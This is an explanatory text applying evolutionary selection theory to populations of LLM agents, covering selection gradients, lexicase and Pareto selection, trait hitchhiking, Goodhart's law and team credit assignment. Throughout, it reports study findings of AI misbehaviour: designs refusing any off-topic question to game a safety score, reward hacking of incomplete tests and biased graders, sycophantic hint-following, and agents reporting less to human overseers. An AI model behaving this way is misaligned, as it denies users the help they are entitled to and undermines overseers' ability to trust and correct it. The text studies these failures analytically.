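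Plant and animal breeders have long had to select on several traits that vary together and that offspring only partly inherit. Their mathematics distinguishes the traits that selection favors from the traits that will change.

The first step comes from a 1983 paper by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, which, according to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, started a cottage industry of field studies. Let s be the list of selection terms, one for each trait, and let P be the table of the traits' variances and covariances among the parents. The **selection gradient** β is

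β = P⁻¹s

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of P. Each entry of β is the slope of relative copies (w divided by its mean) against one trait when the other traits in the table stay fixed.

In the earlier example of eight agents, long status reports spread only because most agents with the better debugging tool happened to write them. The selection terms are 0.25 for the tool and 0.125 for long reports. Each trait has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.125. The formula gives a gradient of 1 for the tool and 0 for long reports, which is correct, since reports had no effect on copying. But the method works only for traits the operator has logged. If the tool were missing from the table, long reports would get a gradient of 0.5.

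The second step predicts the change in the traits' averages:

change in mean traits = Gβ

G is the table of variances and covariances of the part of each trait that copies inherit. If copying is exact, G equals P here and the predicted changes are 0.25 and 0.125, so long reports spread even though their gradient is zero.

For a linear score, the gradient on the measures is proportional to the written weights. The weights therefore describe how much one more point on a measure is worth to an agent, but how the population will change also depends on G.

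The **Smith–Hazel index** works backward from the operator's goals to the weights. H. F. Smith developed it for plants in 1936 and L. N. Hazel for animals in 1943. The list a now holds the value to the operator of a one-point inherited improvement in each measure, and b holds the weights that the score should use:

b = P⁻¹Ga

P and G are the same tables as before, with the measures as traits. Ga gives each measure's covariance with the total inherited value, and P⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the measures. Among all weighted sums, the one with weights b correlates most strongly with that total value, so selecting on it gives the fastest expected improvement for a given strength of selection.

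Suppose test results and peer ratings are equally valuable, so a = (1, 1), and each has a variance of 100. Repeated trials show that 80 of the 100 is inherited for test results but only 20 for ratings, and the rest is luck. Agents that inherit better test results also tend to inherit lower ratings, with a covariance of −20. In tables:

| | Variance of test results | Variance of ratings | Covariance |
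|---|---|---|---|
| P (as measured) | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| G (inherited) | 80 | 20 | −20 |

Then Ga = (80 − 20, −20 + 20) = (60, 0), and multiplying by P⁻¹ gives b = (0.625, 0.125). Test results should therefore get five times the weight of the other measure, even though the two are equally valuable. If the operator keeps the top half of a large population, the total inherited value rises by about 4.9 points a round with these weights and 3.8 with equal ones.

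Unlike breeders, operators of agents can run an identical agent many times and so separate inherited differences from luck. But they seldom know a, because that requires knowing what a point of speed or peer rating is worth to the final outcome. If the goal is contribution alone, they instead need each measure's covariance with contribution, which they can estimate only by measuring some agents' contributions directly.

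They also seldom have enough agents. With ten measures, P and G each contain 55 different numbers, and if the population has ten agents or fewer, P has no inverse. Both tables can also change whenever a language model rewrites the agents, so an operator would have to keep estimating them.

### Selection without a sum

An operator can also avoid the sum by using **Pareto selection**, which takes parents from the Pareto front, the set of agents that no other agent dominates. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

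Suppose three agents score 100 and 20, 20 and 100, and 70 and 70 on two measures. All three are on the Pareto front. An equal-weight average ranks the third agent first, with 70 against 60 for each of the two specialists. If the third agent scored 55 on both measures, it would still be on the front, but no choice of weights would rank it first, because at least one specialist would always average 60 or more. Yu and colleagues mention this limit of weighted sums, but it probably mattered little on their tasks, where better designs often improved functionality and security together.

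Pareto selection weakens quickly as measures are added. With two independent measures and no ties, the chance that one of two random agents dominates the other is one half. With ten measures it is about 1 in 500, so nearly every agent is on the Pareto front and selection hardly removes any.

**Lexicase selection** uses the measures one at a time. To choose each parent, it puts the measures in a new random order, keeps only the agents that are best on the first, then only those among them that are best on the second, and so on until one agent is left or the measures run out. If several agents remain, it picks one at random. Epsilon-lexicase selection also keeps agents that are close to the best, for measures with many possible values, where exact ties are rare.

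Among the three agents above, lexicase selection picks each specialist half the time and never picks the agent at 70 and 70. In the earlier team, the fast closer leads on three measures and the checker on one, so lexicase picks the checker as a parent a quarter of the time. The threshold of 60 on the weighted sum had deleted it. Lexicase has no weights, but the number of measures that cover a trait has a similar effect. If the operator split speed into five nearly identical measures, the checker's chance would fall to one in eight.

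*Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* (Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues, 2022) compared selection methods on small computer programs that had to perform 22 logical and arithmetic functions. Each method was run 50 times, with 1,000 programs and 55,000 generations per run. Lexicase selection produced a program that performed all 22 functions in 47 of its runs. The three methods that ranked programs by the number of functions performed (copying the single best, keeping the top tenth, and tournaments) succeeded only once between them in 150 runs. Plain Pareto selection never succeeded and did worse than all three, perhaps because pass-or-fail results gave it too little information.

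In a second experiment, Lalejini and colleagues scored whole populations of self-copying programs on 18 functions and chose which populations would start new ones. Lexicase came first again, but Pareto selection came second, even though it kept about 83 of the 96 populations in each cycle. Both preserved more kinds of population than the methods that added up the scores.

Results on symbolic regression, the search for formulas that fit data, are less one-sided. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that lexicase beat one Pareto-based method on 13 datasets and lost on 5, and beat another on 10 and lost on 2, though that second method was much faster. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, defend the aggregate score. They ran tournaments on average error, using a different tenth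 of the training examples in each generation. The tournaments performed about as well as epsilon-lexicase selection, took much less time, and kept the population nearly as diverse. This suggests that much of the benefit of lexicase comes from changing the criteria from one choice to the next, which an operator can also do with a sum. But the criteria in these tournaments were all the same kind of error, so the result may not carry over to measures as different as speed and safety.

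Lexicase can also have trouble when improving one measure makes another worse. In the mathematical model in *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024), it performs surprisingly well with a suitable population size, while epsilon-lexicase performs less well.

Researchers have begun to use both methods on language-model systems. *SEPO* (2026) evolves prompts, choosing parents by lexicase selection 80% of the time and at random otherwise. Jiang and colleagues evolve the written policy that an agent follows for a single request, and keep every policy that no other policy dominates. On 180 travel-planning requests, their method's task scores were 0.04 to 0.08 higher, on a scale of 0 to 1, than those from selection by the equal-weight sum with all three language models.

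The Pareto archive probably explains little of that lead. In a test with one of the models, removing it lowered the improvement over the unevolved agent only from 0.096 to 0.087. The weighted sum was also a weak baseline, because with all three models, running the original policy seven times and picking one result gave higher task scores than selecting by the weighted sum.

### Searching for capability and safety together

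*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used Pareto selection to search for designs that were both capable and safe. Each design was a program that coordinated several language-model agents. The search started from seven designs by human researchers, and in each round a language model wrote ten new ones by altering or combining parent designs. Rosser and Foerster grouped the designs by code similarity and took parents from each group's Pareto front, which kept different kinds of design in the population. Safety was the share of harmful or manipulative prompts that a design handled safely, as judged by a language model.

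Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times for 20 rounds, each time with a different capability test. The best starting design scored 40.8% on safety. The designs they selected from the three runs scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, an average relative improvement of 79.4% over that starting design. They report that capability held steady or rose, which is true for two of the tests. But on the reading test, the selected design scored 62.0, while the starting designs scored between 61.4 and 78.0.

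The safest design scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on a test of helpful answers, where every starting design scored above 85%. Rosser and Foerster found that some designs raised their safety scores by refusing to answer any question outside their field. Pareto selection does not prevent this, because a design with the highest safety score stays on the Pareto front however unhelpful it is.

Pareto selection also doesn't determine which design on the front to use. Rosser and Foerster chose the one with the highest sum of capability and safety, after excluding those that had gamed the safety test. Without that exclusion, the unhelpful design would have ranked above the one they selected from the same run, with a sum of 31.2 + 95.2 = 126.4 compared with 36.8 + 49.2 = 86.0.

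Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety measure, so that the search favored capable designs that gave unsafe answers. After ten rounds, the least safe design answered unsafely 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the least safe starting design, a difference within the margin of error. The later design's capability was still within the range of the starting designs, so a capability test alone would not have exposed it. When they selected for capability alone, safety improved only modestly. The formula at the start of this section predicts this if capability and safety have little covariance among the designs.

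## Which traits spread though nobody scores them?

A trait that no measure covers still has a selection term if it varies with something the operator scores. Breeders call the resulting change a correlated response. Sometimes one mechanism produces both traits. Working through problems step by step, for example, tends to make an agent both more accurate and more expensive to run. In other cases the traits have separate causes but occur in the same agents, like the better debugging tool and the long status reports in the earlier example. If the operator copies agents whole, the reports spread with the tool, which biologists call hitchhiking.

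An operator can separate a tool from a reporting habit by combining parts of different agents. That would not make step-by-step work any cheaper.

### A market that charged for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues built their experiment around the link between accuracy and cost. Each run had 25 rounds, and in each round 20 agents answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off. They differed only in their system prompts, which were also the only thing a new agent inherited.

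Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (word fragment) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced it with a reworded copy of a prompt drawn at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round.

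To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market. The agents could not deliberately adapt, because they had no memory, got no feedback and were never given the payment rule. The model that reworded the prompts was not given it either.

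In a third condition, the neutral control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
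| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where it was not part of the score. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly the same within each condition, including the neutral one, so the link comes from the language model and not from the market. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, and selection against token use removed the working. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

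Accuracy in the neutral control rose from 38% to 67%, and token use also rose, but neither change was statistically significant with ten runs. Both may still be real, since rewording could tend to make prompts more elaborate regardless of their scores. The control is therefore a better baseline than the first round. Compared with the control, the accuracy market raised final accuracy by 27 points, rather than the 57 measured from the first round, and the token market lowered it by 57 points rather than 27. Token use in the accuracy market did not end significantly above the control, so only the token market provides evidence of a correlated response.

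Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that such evolution can happen. They used one model and one simple task, and they used a pilot to adjust the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents did not trade or communicate. The two markets differ in fines and token charges, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. The researchers expect inaccurate agents to do worse wherever someone checks the work, but they note that in some fields nobody can or does. They also note that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them.

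The experiments did not include a market that charges for both errors and tokens. Such a market could favor agents that are both accurate and brief only if the two traits can vary separately. The correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy leaves about a third of the variance in accuracy unexplained, but some of that is luck, because the average agent answered only about nine problems.

### What a founder passes on

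In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral control, although the two conditions replaced almost the same number of agents per round. The accuracy market replaced fewer than half as many agents per round but still lost more lineages than the control.

When one lineage takes over, everything in its founder's prompt can spread with it, except what rewording changes. That can include a persona or an odd formatting rule unrelated to brevity. Repeated runs help distinguish these incidental traits from traits that share a mechanism with the score. Incidental traits depend on which founder happened to win, so they should differ from run to run. A shared mechanism should push the unscored trait in the same direction every time. Consistent with this, no token-market run ended with higher accuracy than any accuracy-market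 run.

Geneticists have the same difficulty with microbes. Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, warn that finding a mutation in an evolved lineage does not prove it was useful, because selection can carry even a harmful mutation to high frequency alongside a beneficial one. In *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity*, twelve yeast clones evolved on low sugar had 1,521 mutations between them, and only 80, about 5%, appeared to cause the improvement. The yeast strain mutated unusually fast, so mutations that spread without being useful are probably less common in other populations.

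To find the 80, the researchers crossed each evolved clone with its ancestor and selected the offspring that grew well on low sugar. Mutations that gave a strong advantage appeared in nearly all of these offspring, while hitchhikers appeared in about half. An operator could test an evolved prompt in a similar way by building many versions, each with a random half of the new instructions, and checking which instructions nearly all the high scorers share.

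### Drift in small populations

Traits also spread by chance. Each founder in the neutral control began with 5% of the population. After 25 rounds of random replacement, only about a third of the founding lineages were left, and the largest made up 32% of the agents. An operator who saw only one such run might look for an advantage that the winning prompt didn't have.

Drift is stronger in small populations. Suppose half the agents have a habit that does not affect copying, and the operator replaces the whole population with copies of randomly chosen parents. The habit's share typically moves by about 11 percentage points in one round if there are 20 agents, but by about one point if there are 2,000.

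Small populations also make hitchhiking more likely. Among 20 agents, two unrelated traits typically have a chance correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, compared with 0.02 among 2,000. If one of the traits raises the score, selection changes the other too. Agents in the same run also share ancestors, so a habit found in all 20 may have arisen only once. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore based their significance tests on the ten runs per condition rather than the hundreds of agents in them.

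### Whole copying and recombination

In the debugging tool example, the share of agents writing long reports rose by 12.5 percentage points in the first round. If agents were copied whole, it would rise by another 7.5 points in the second. Each new agent could instead have two parents, chosen independently, and take its prompt from either one at random and its tools from either one at random. This would halve the covariance between the tool and long reports, so the second-round rise would average 3.75 points. If the prompt and tools always came from different parents, the second-round rise would average zero.

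Copying agents whole also keeps useful traits apart. Two lineages may each find an improvement, but no agent will have both unless one lineage rediscovers what the other found. Weng and colleagues let parent agents read each other's logs and code changes partly to overcome this isolation.

Recombination does not always prevent hitchhiking. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest evolved strings of 64 binary digits, divided into eight blocks. A string earned points for each block of all 1s. They expected a genetic algorithm, which cuts and joins pairs of strings, to assemble the blocks quickly, but it needed 61,334 evaluations on average. A method that flipped one random digit at a time and kept any result that was no worse needed an average of 6,179.

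Hitchhiking was at least part of the reason. When a string completed a block, its descendants spread through the population and carried along any 0s it had elsewhere. A single cut rarely separates neighboring digits, so 0s close to the completed block were especially hard to lose. In preliminary runs, Mitchell and colleagues reduced the problem considerably with a population of 2,000, much weaker selection, and 24 meaningless digits between blocks. Instructions in the same paragraph of a prompt will likewise keep spreading together if an operator recombines prompts by swapping whole paragraphs.

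Evidence from living populations is harder to interpret. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, tracked a gene variant that raises the mutation rate about 60-fold. The variant increased in all ten asexual populations of cells with two sets of chromosomes, apparently by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations, and declined in every sexual population. But it also declined in asexual cells with one set of chromosomes. Raynes and colleagues concluded that the variant's own harm to fitness could explain its decline in the sexual populations without any effect of recombination.

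Some designers of AI agents now use language models to combine parent agents. In *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the code of two parents along with samples of their successes and failures, then writes a new program. Test accuracy on a set of multilingual math problems was 91.6% with these samples and 56.7% without them. On abstract puzzles, the gain was only 1.3 points. Both versions recombined parents, so the comparison does not show how many hitchhiking traits recombination removes.

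*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct safeguard. A language model receives the problems on which each parent prompt did best and judges whether specific principles in the prompt explain those wins, since a single win can be luck. It then edits the best prompt to add what the other parents do better.

A merged prompt may also inherit less than the operator intended. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* reports that free rewriting moved an agent's behavior only about a third as far toward the second parent as requested. Appending short rules taken from the second parent's behavior worked better, but it leaves the first parent's prompt intact, so it cannot remove a hitchhiking trait from that prompt.

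### Selection among the outputs of one model

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that earn a reward. The population under selection is all the answers a single model could give to a set of prompts, and nobody copies or deletes an agent.

The number of copies w is replaced by ω, which is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer whose probability rises from 2% to 3% has an ω of 1.5, as if it had left 1.5 copies. The average ω is 1, so the selection term for a trait s is Cov(ω, s). If the trait is a property of the text, the transmission term is zero, because training does not change what a given text contains. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the selection term moves it and the reward does not explicitly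 target it, whether or not it shares a mechanism with the reward.

The first test of the idea was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, small enough to calculate every term exactly. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. It also either had or lacked a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. During training, the trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in both cases.

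The second experiment measured sycophancy, here the tendency to follow a user's suggestion even when it is wrong. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four options, adding hints such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of hints that were right was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. They ran each condition three times. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it.

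The final model followed almost every wrong hint in one of three runs with 50% accurate hints, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%. In runs with less accurate hints or none, wrong hints had almost no effect on the final model. Averaged over runs, the sum of the covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 in every condition.

But following hints was less incidental than the trait in the simulation, because it earned reward even though the reward was not based on hints. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying the hint beats guessing only if more than a quarter of the hints are right. Sycophancy took over exactly when that was the case.

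In the third experiment, the researchers studied a model during training on math word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. They tracked ten features that correlated with reward before training, half of them positively and half negatively, and five controls that did not. The positively correlated features generally rose, the negatively correlated ones fell, and the controls stayed near their starting levels overall. The predicted and observed changes in the ten reward-correlated features had a correlation of 0.98.

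The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. The "prediction" comes after the fact, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, because calculating ω requires the model as it is after the training step. The Price equation is also true by definition, so the 0.98 mainly shows that 512 sampled answers were enough to estimate the covariance. The more informative result is that a feature's initial correlation with reward usually indicated which way the feature would move.

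In this experiment, training only the layers after the measured one kept the transmission term at zero. When all layers were trained, the selection and transmission terms sometimes had opposite signs. Over the first three steps of one run, selection raised one feature's level by about 0.10, but the same text came to activate the feature less, which lowered its level by 0.14.

The covariance calculation applies to populations of agents too, but the transmission term is less likely to be zero because rewriting a prompt can change an agent's traits. Drift is also much stronger in a population of 20 agents than among the thousands of answers in a training run.

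All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so rewarding some can change others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with goblins and other creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Mentions of these creatures also increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality, where the reward did not apply. In a population of agents that share a fixed model, however, copying one agent's prompt does not change how the others behave. That agent's habits spread only as its lineage grows, or if agents exchange parts or learn from each other.

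### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the task the designer intended. A trait that spreads unscored may earn nothing. One way to tell them apart is to remove the trait and score the agent again. The score falls if the trait was a successful hack, but stays the same or rises if it was a pure hitchhiker.

By this test, following hints is closer to a hack, because a model that had learned only to copy hints would lose reward if it stopped. The token market is less clear. It looks like reward hacking because an operator who wants correct sums but charges only for tokens has chosen a poor score. But as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, no agent was exploiting a rule, since none knew of one. Wrong answers were also no more profitable than right answers that used the same number of tokens.

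An operator can fix a hack by correcting the score, but hitchhikers can spread even if the score measures exactly what the operator wants. Soubki and colleagues suggest tracking unwanted traits throughout training and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward, though they have not tested the penalty. For agents, that would mean adding a measure of each unwanted trait to the composite score with a negative weight. The penalty only helps against traits that someone has thought to look for.

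### When a hitchhiker is harmless

Many hitchhiking traits are probably harmless, meaning that they affect neither the agent's contribution nor its costs. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* cites a study of 116 hitchhiking mutations in yeast, of which about 80% were neutral and only about 3% significantly harmful. But it also estimates that 88% of all mutations do harm too small for most growth tests to detect, and that these effects add up. Likewise, if each of a hundred unnecessary instructions lowered an agent's success rate by 0.1%, together they would lower it by almost 10%.

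Selection offers some protection against traits that lower the score a lot, because agents with those traits are copied less. It doesn't protect against harm that the score doesn't measure, such as the wrong answers in the token market, and scores often don't measure safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents can become less safe as they revise their own workflows, and that even a seemingly harmless change, such as adding a step that combines several answers, may increase unsafe behavior.

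A trait can also be harmless at first and become harmful later. The 0s that hitchhiked in Mitchell and colleagues' strings did not lower any string's score when they spread, but they slowed the search for the remaining blocks.

Traits that nobody scores can also change for the better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Their model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model that had the same amount of training without this addition. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved behavior in other fields. The links between traits can also be weak, as they were between capability and safety in the search by Rosser and Foerster.

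## When does a high score fail to reflect an agent's contribution?

Any gap between an agent's score and its contribution can go into a single remainder. Measure contribution in points, like the score, and write

**S = C + G**

Here G, the agent's gaming, is the part of the score S that does not come from the contribution C. Gaming in this sense does not have to be intentional. An agent that happens to get easy tasks has a high G, and an agent whose help goes unrecorded has a low G.

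Suppose that one working feature a week is worth 5 points in the earlier team. The fast closer's score of 82 then consists of 10 points from contribution and 72 from gaming, while the checker's score of 52 consists of 50 points from contribution and 2 from gaming.

Suppose again that copies rise linearly with the score, so that w = c + d × S. The covariance of copies with contribution is then d × Cov(C + G, C), and their covariance with gaming is d × Cov(C + G, G). Expanding both and dividing by mean w gives the two selection terms:

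change in mean C = (d / mean w) × [Var(C) + Cov(C, G)]

change in mean G = (d / mean w) × [Var(G) + Cov(C, G)]

The two brackets add up to Var(S), which cannot be negative, so selection never lowers the mean score. It lowers the mean contribution only if Cov(C, G) is below −Var(C). The size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so this can happen only if gaming varies more than contribution.

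For the closer and the checker, Var(C) is 400 and Cov(C, G) is −700. Their sum is −300, and dividing by the mean score of 67 gives a loss of about 4.5 points, which equals the 0.9 features a week found earlier. A different exchange rate between features and points would change how the score splits between C and G, but the result would still be a loss.

In a larger population with Var(C) = 1, Var(G) = 4 and Cov(C, G) = −1.5, mean contribution changes in proportion to Var(C) + Cov(C, G) = −0.5, and mean gaming in proportion to Var(G) + Cov(C, G) = 2.5. The mean score changes in proportion to their sum, 2. With proportional copying and a mean score of 20, each round would raise the mean score by 0.1 and lower mean contribution by 0.025. If the covariance were −0.5 instead, mean contribution would rise, but seven eighths of the gain in score would still come from gaming.

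Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a closely related ratio. If the goal (C) and the error in measuring it (G) are normally distributed, each extra point of a very high score (S) comes with (Var(C) + Cov(C, G)) / Var(S) points of the goal. This ratio is −0.25 in the example. Their proof assumes the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a negative ratio.

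A large G is harmless if every agent has the same one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a scorer still ranks results correctly if it adds a constant to every one. If agents are copied in proportion to their scores, though, the constant would weaken selection.

### Pure noise

Luck also counts as G, but copies do not inherit it. Because luck does not covary with contribution, the bracket for contribution is Var(C), however large the variance of luck. Under the linear rule, luck therefore leaves the expected gain in contribution unchanged but makes the actual gain more variable. But a rule that keeps the top fraction raises contribution more slowly when luck affects scores, because lucky agents take some of the places. If contribution has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 4, keeping the top half raises mean contribution by about 0.36 per round,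 compared with 0.80 without luck.

If the noise in the score is independent of contribution, giving higher scorers at least as many copies as lower scorers can't reduce the expected contribution. But stricter selection can do worse than lenient selection. Suppose a scoring bug gives ten random agents out of a thousand a huge bonus. Keeping the top 100 selects those ten and the 90 best of the rest, while keeping the top ten selects only the ten random agents, so the expected contribution doesn't improve.

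*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this case in general. The problem is slight when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are much more common than very large contributions, score and contribution become negatively correlated among the top scores.

### Goodhart's law

The covariances can also change during selection. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A later, better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

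They call the effect of noise *regressional*. The higher the score, the more of it is likely to be error. Selection by score also creates a negative correlation between contribution and gaming among the agents it keeps, since an agent that contributes little survives only if it games a lot. If the two start out independent with a variance of 1 each, and the operator keeps the top half, their correlation among the survivors is about −0.47. The bracket for contribution (its variance plus its covariance with gaming) falls from 1 to 0.36. Further rounds shrink it more, but with normal distributions and exact copying it never turns negative, because the slope of contribution against score stays the same. Selection can start to lower contribution only if the relationship between contribution and score changes.

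In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between score and contribution changes because selection moves the population outside the range where the operator observed it. Coding agents that close 20 tasks a week may well deliver more than those that close five, but an agent might have to pick trivial tasks or split large ones into pieces to close 60. The operator couldn't see this in the first generation's records, since no agent in it came near 60. The risk is especially high in evolving populations because each generation is copied from the top scorers of the one before.

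In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. In a population of agents, a rewrite that adds "answer at length" to a prompt has the same effect.

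*Adversarial* Goodhart requires agents that have their own goals and influence the measure. The standard example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed the snakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the language models of 2022 too weak for such strategies but expected later models to be capable of them.

A useful measure can fail quickly during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded coding models for passing an incomplete set of tests. The pass rate on those tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The incomplete tests were probably a reasonable guide to real quality for the first hundred steps.

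In other cases the measure is poor from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned increasing reward, but the correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero and was often negative. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

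An operator can't assume that a score will stay reliable for a fixed number of rounds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in a scorer and found that models began to exploit them at very different times. A high correlation between score and contribution in the first generation doesn't guarantee that the score will stay reliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) measures the correlation between reward and goal under the starting policy, and defines reward hacking as optimization that leaves the true result below that policy's.

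All four experiments and analyses concern training models rather than copying agents. Wahi argues that the same failure can occur when an operator only selects among outputs or revises prompts. In one production system, a revised prompt used the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Larger searches are also more likely to find rare scoring errors. If one output in a thousand exploits a flaw, the chance of finding at least one such output is about 1% in ten samples and about 63% in a thousand.

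### One score for the team, or one for each agent?

To keep agents from gaming the score, an operator has to measure each agent's contribution, which is hard when agents work together. The easiest approach is to give every member the team's result as its score. But then an agent's traits don't affect how often it is copied relative to its teammates, so a free rider leaves as many descendants as the agents that did the work. Only selection between teams can act against free riding. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free riding among the recurring failures of language-model teams trained on a shared reward.

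A team member can contribute little without being a free rider in this sense. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent planned and the other reasoned through the steps. When the two shared a reward, the reasoning agent lost influence until it often just summarized or copied the planner. The pair's score on a set of math problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Part of the cause was that the training formula divided by the number of turns, which favored short exchanges. Removing that division, rewarding influence and letting the reasoning agent restart raised the score to 78.4%.

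Shared rewards can also work well. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent and up to eight specialists on one team reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, their average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. All nine agents used the same parameters, so an agent that did little work could not multiply at the expense of one that did more, as it could in a population of separately copied agents. As training went on, however, the agents reported less to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, possibly because no reward depended on such reports.

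Scoring each agent alone removes the free rider's advantage, but it also gives no credit for helping others. An agent may also earn points for work that others made possible, as in some early populations of evolving rules. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) compared language models' solo scores with their contributions to joint systems, measured as the drop in performance when a model was removed. Across five pools of models and three families of collaboration methods, solo score and contribution had no statistically significant relation in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. Measurement error may hide part of the relation, since each contribution is the difference between two noisy results. Even so, solo scores would have been a poor basis for choosing team members.

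Training on solo scores usually improved the joint system. It did so in 19 of 24 settings with one standard training method and in 21 of 24 with another. In one of the exceptions, a model's solo score rose by 6.2 points while the joint system's score fell by 3.6.

Feng and colleagues then trained a model on the joint system's result while its three partners stayed fixed, which improved the system in all 24 settings. The joint result worked as a measure of the model's contribution here because the partners' result without the model was the same for every version of it, so subtracting that constant would not have changed which version did best. An operator can compare candidates for one position in the same way, by putting each in turn into the same team, on the same tasks, and scoring the team.

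### Difference rewards

When every member varies, the operator needs a separate baseline for each. Wolpert and Tumer worked out the theory in the 1990s and 2000s. A **difference reward** is the team's result minus an amount that does not depend on the agent's own actions:

D = V(team) − V(team without the agent)

V stands for the value of the outcome. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. Contribution in the team with the checker was measured the same way.

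An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the team's result, because it cannot affect the amount subtracted. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property *factored*. The shared team score is also factored, but it carries only a weak signal of each agent's contribution. If 100 agents' outputs add up and fluctuate independently by similar amounts, only about 1% of the variation in the team's total comes from any one agent. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the strength of an agent's own signal *learnability*, and notes that a collective generally cannot have both factored rewards and perfect learnability for all its agents. A solo score is easy to learn from but may not be factored. Difference rewards are factored and, according to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, usually have far better learnability than the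 team score.

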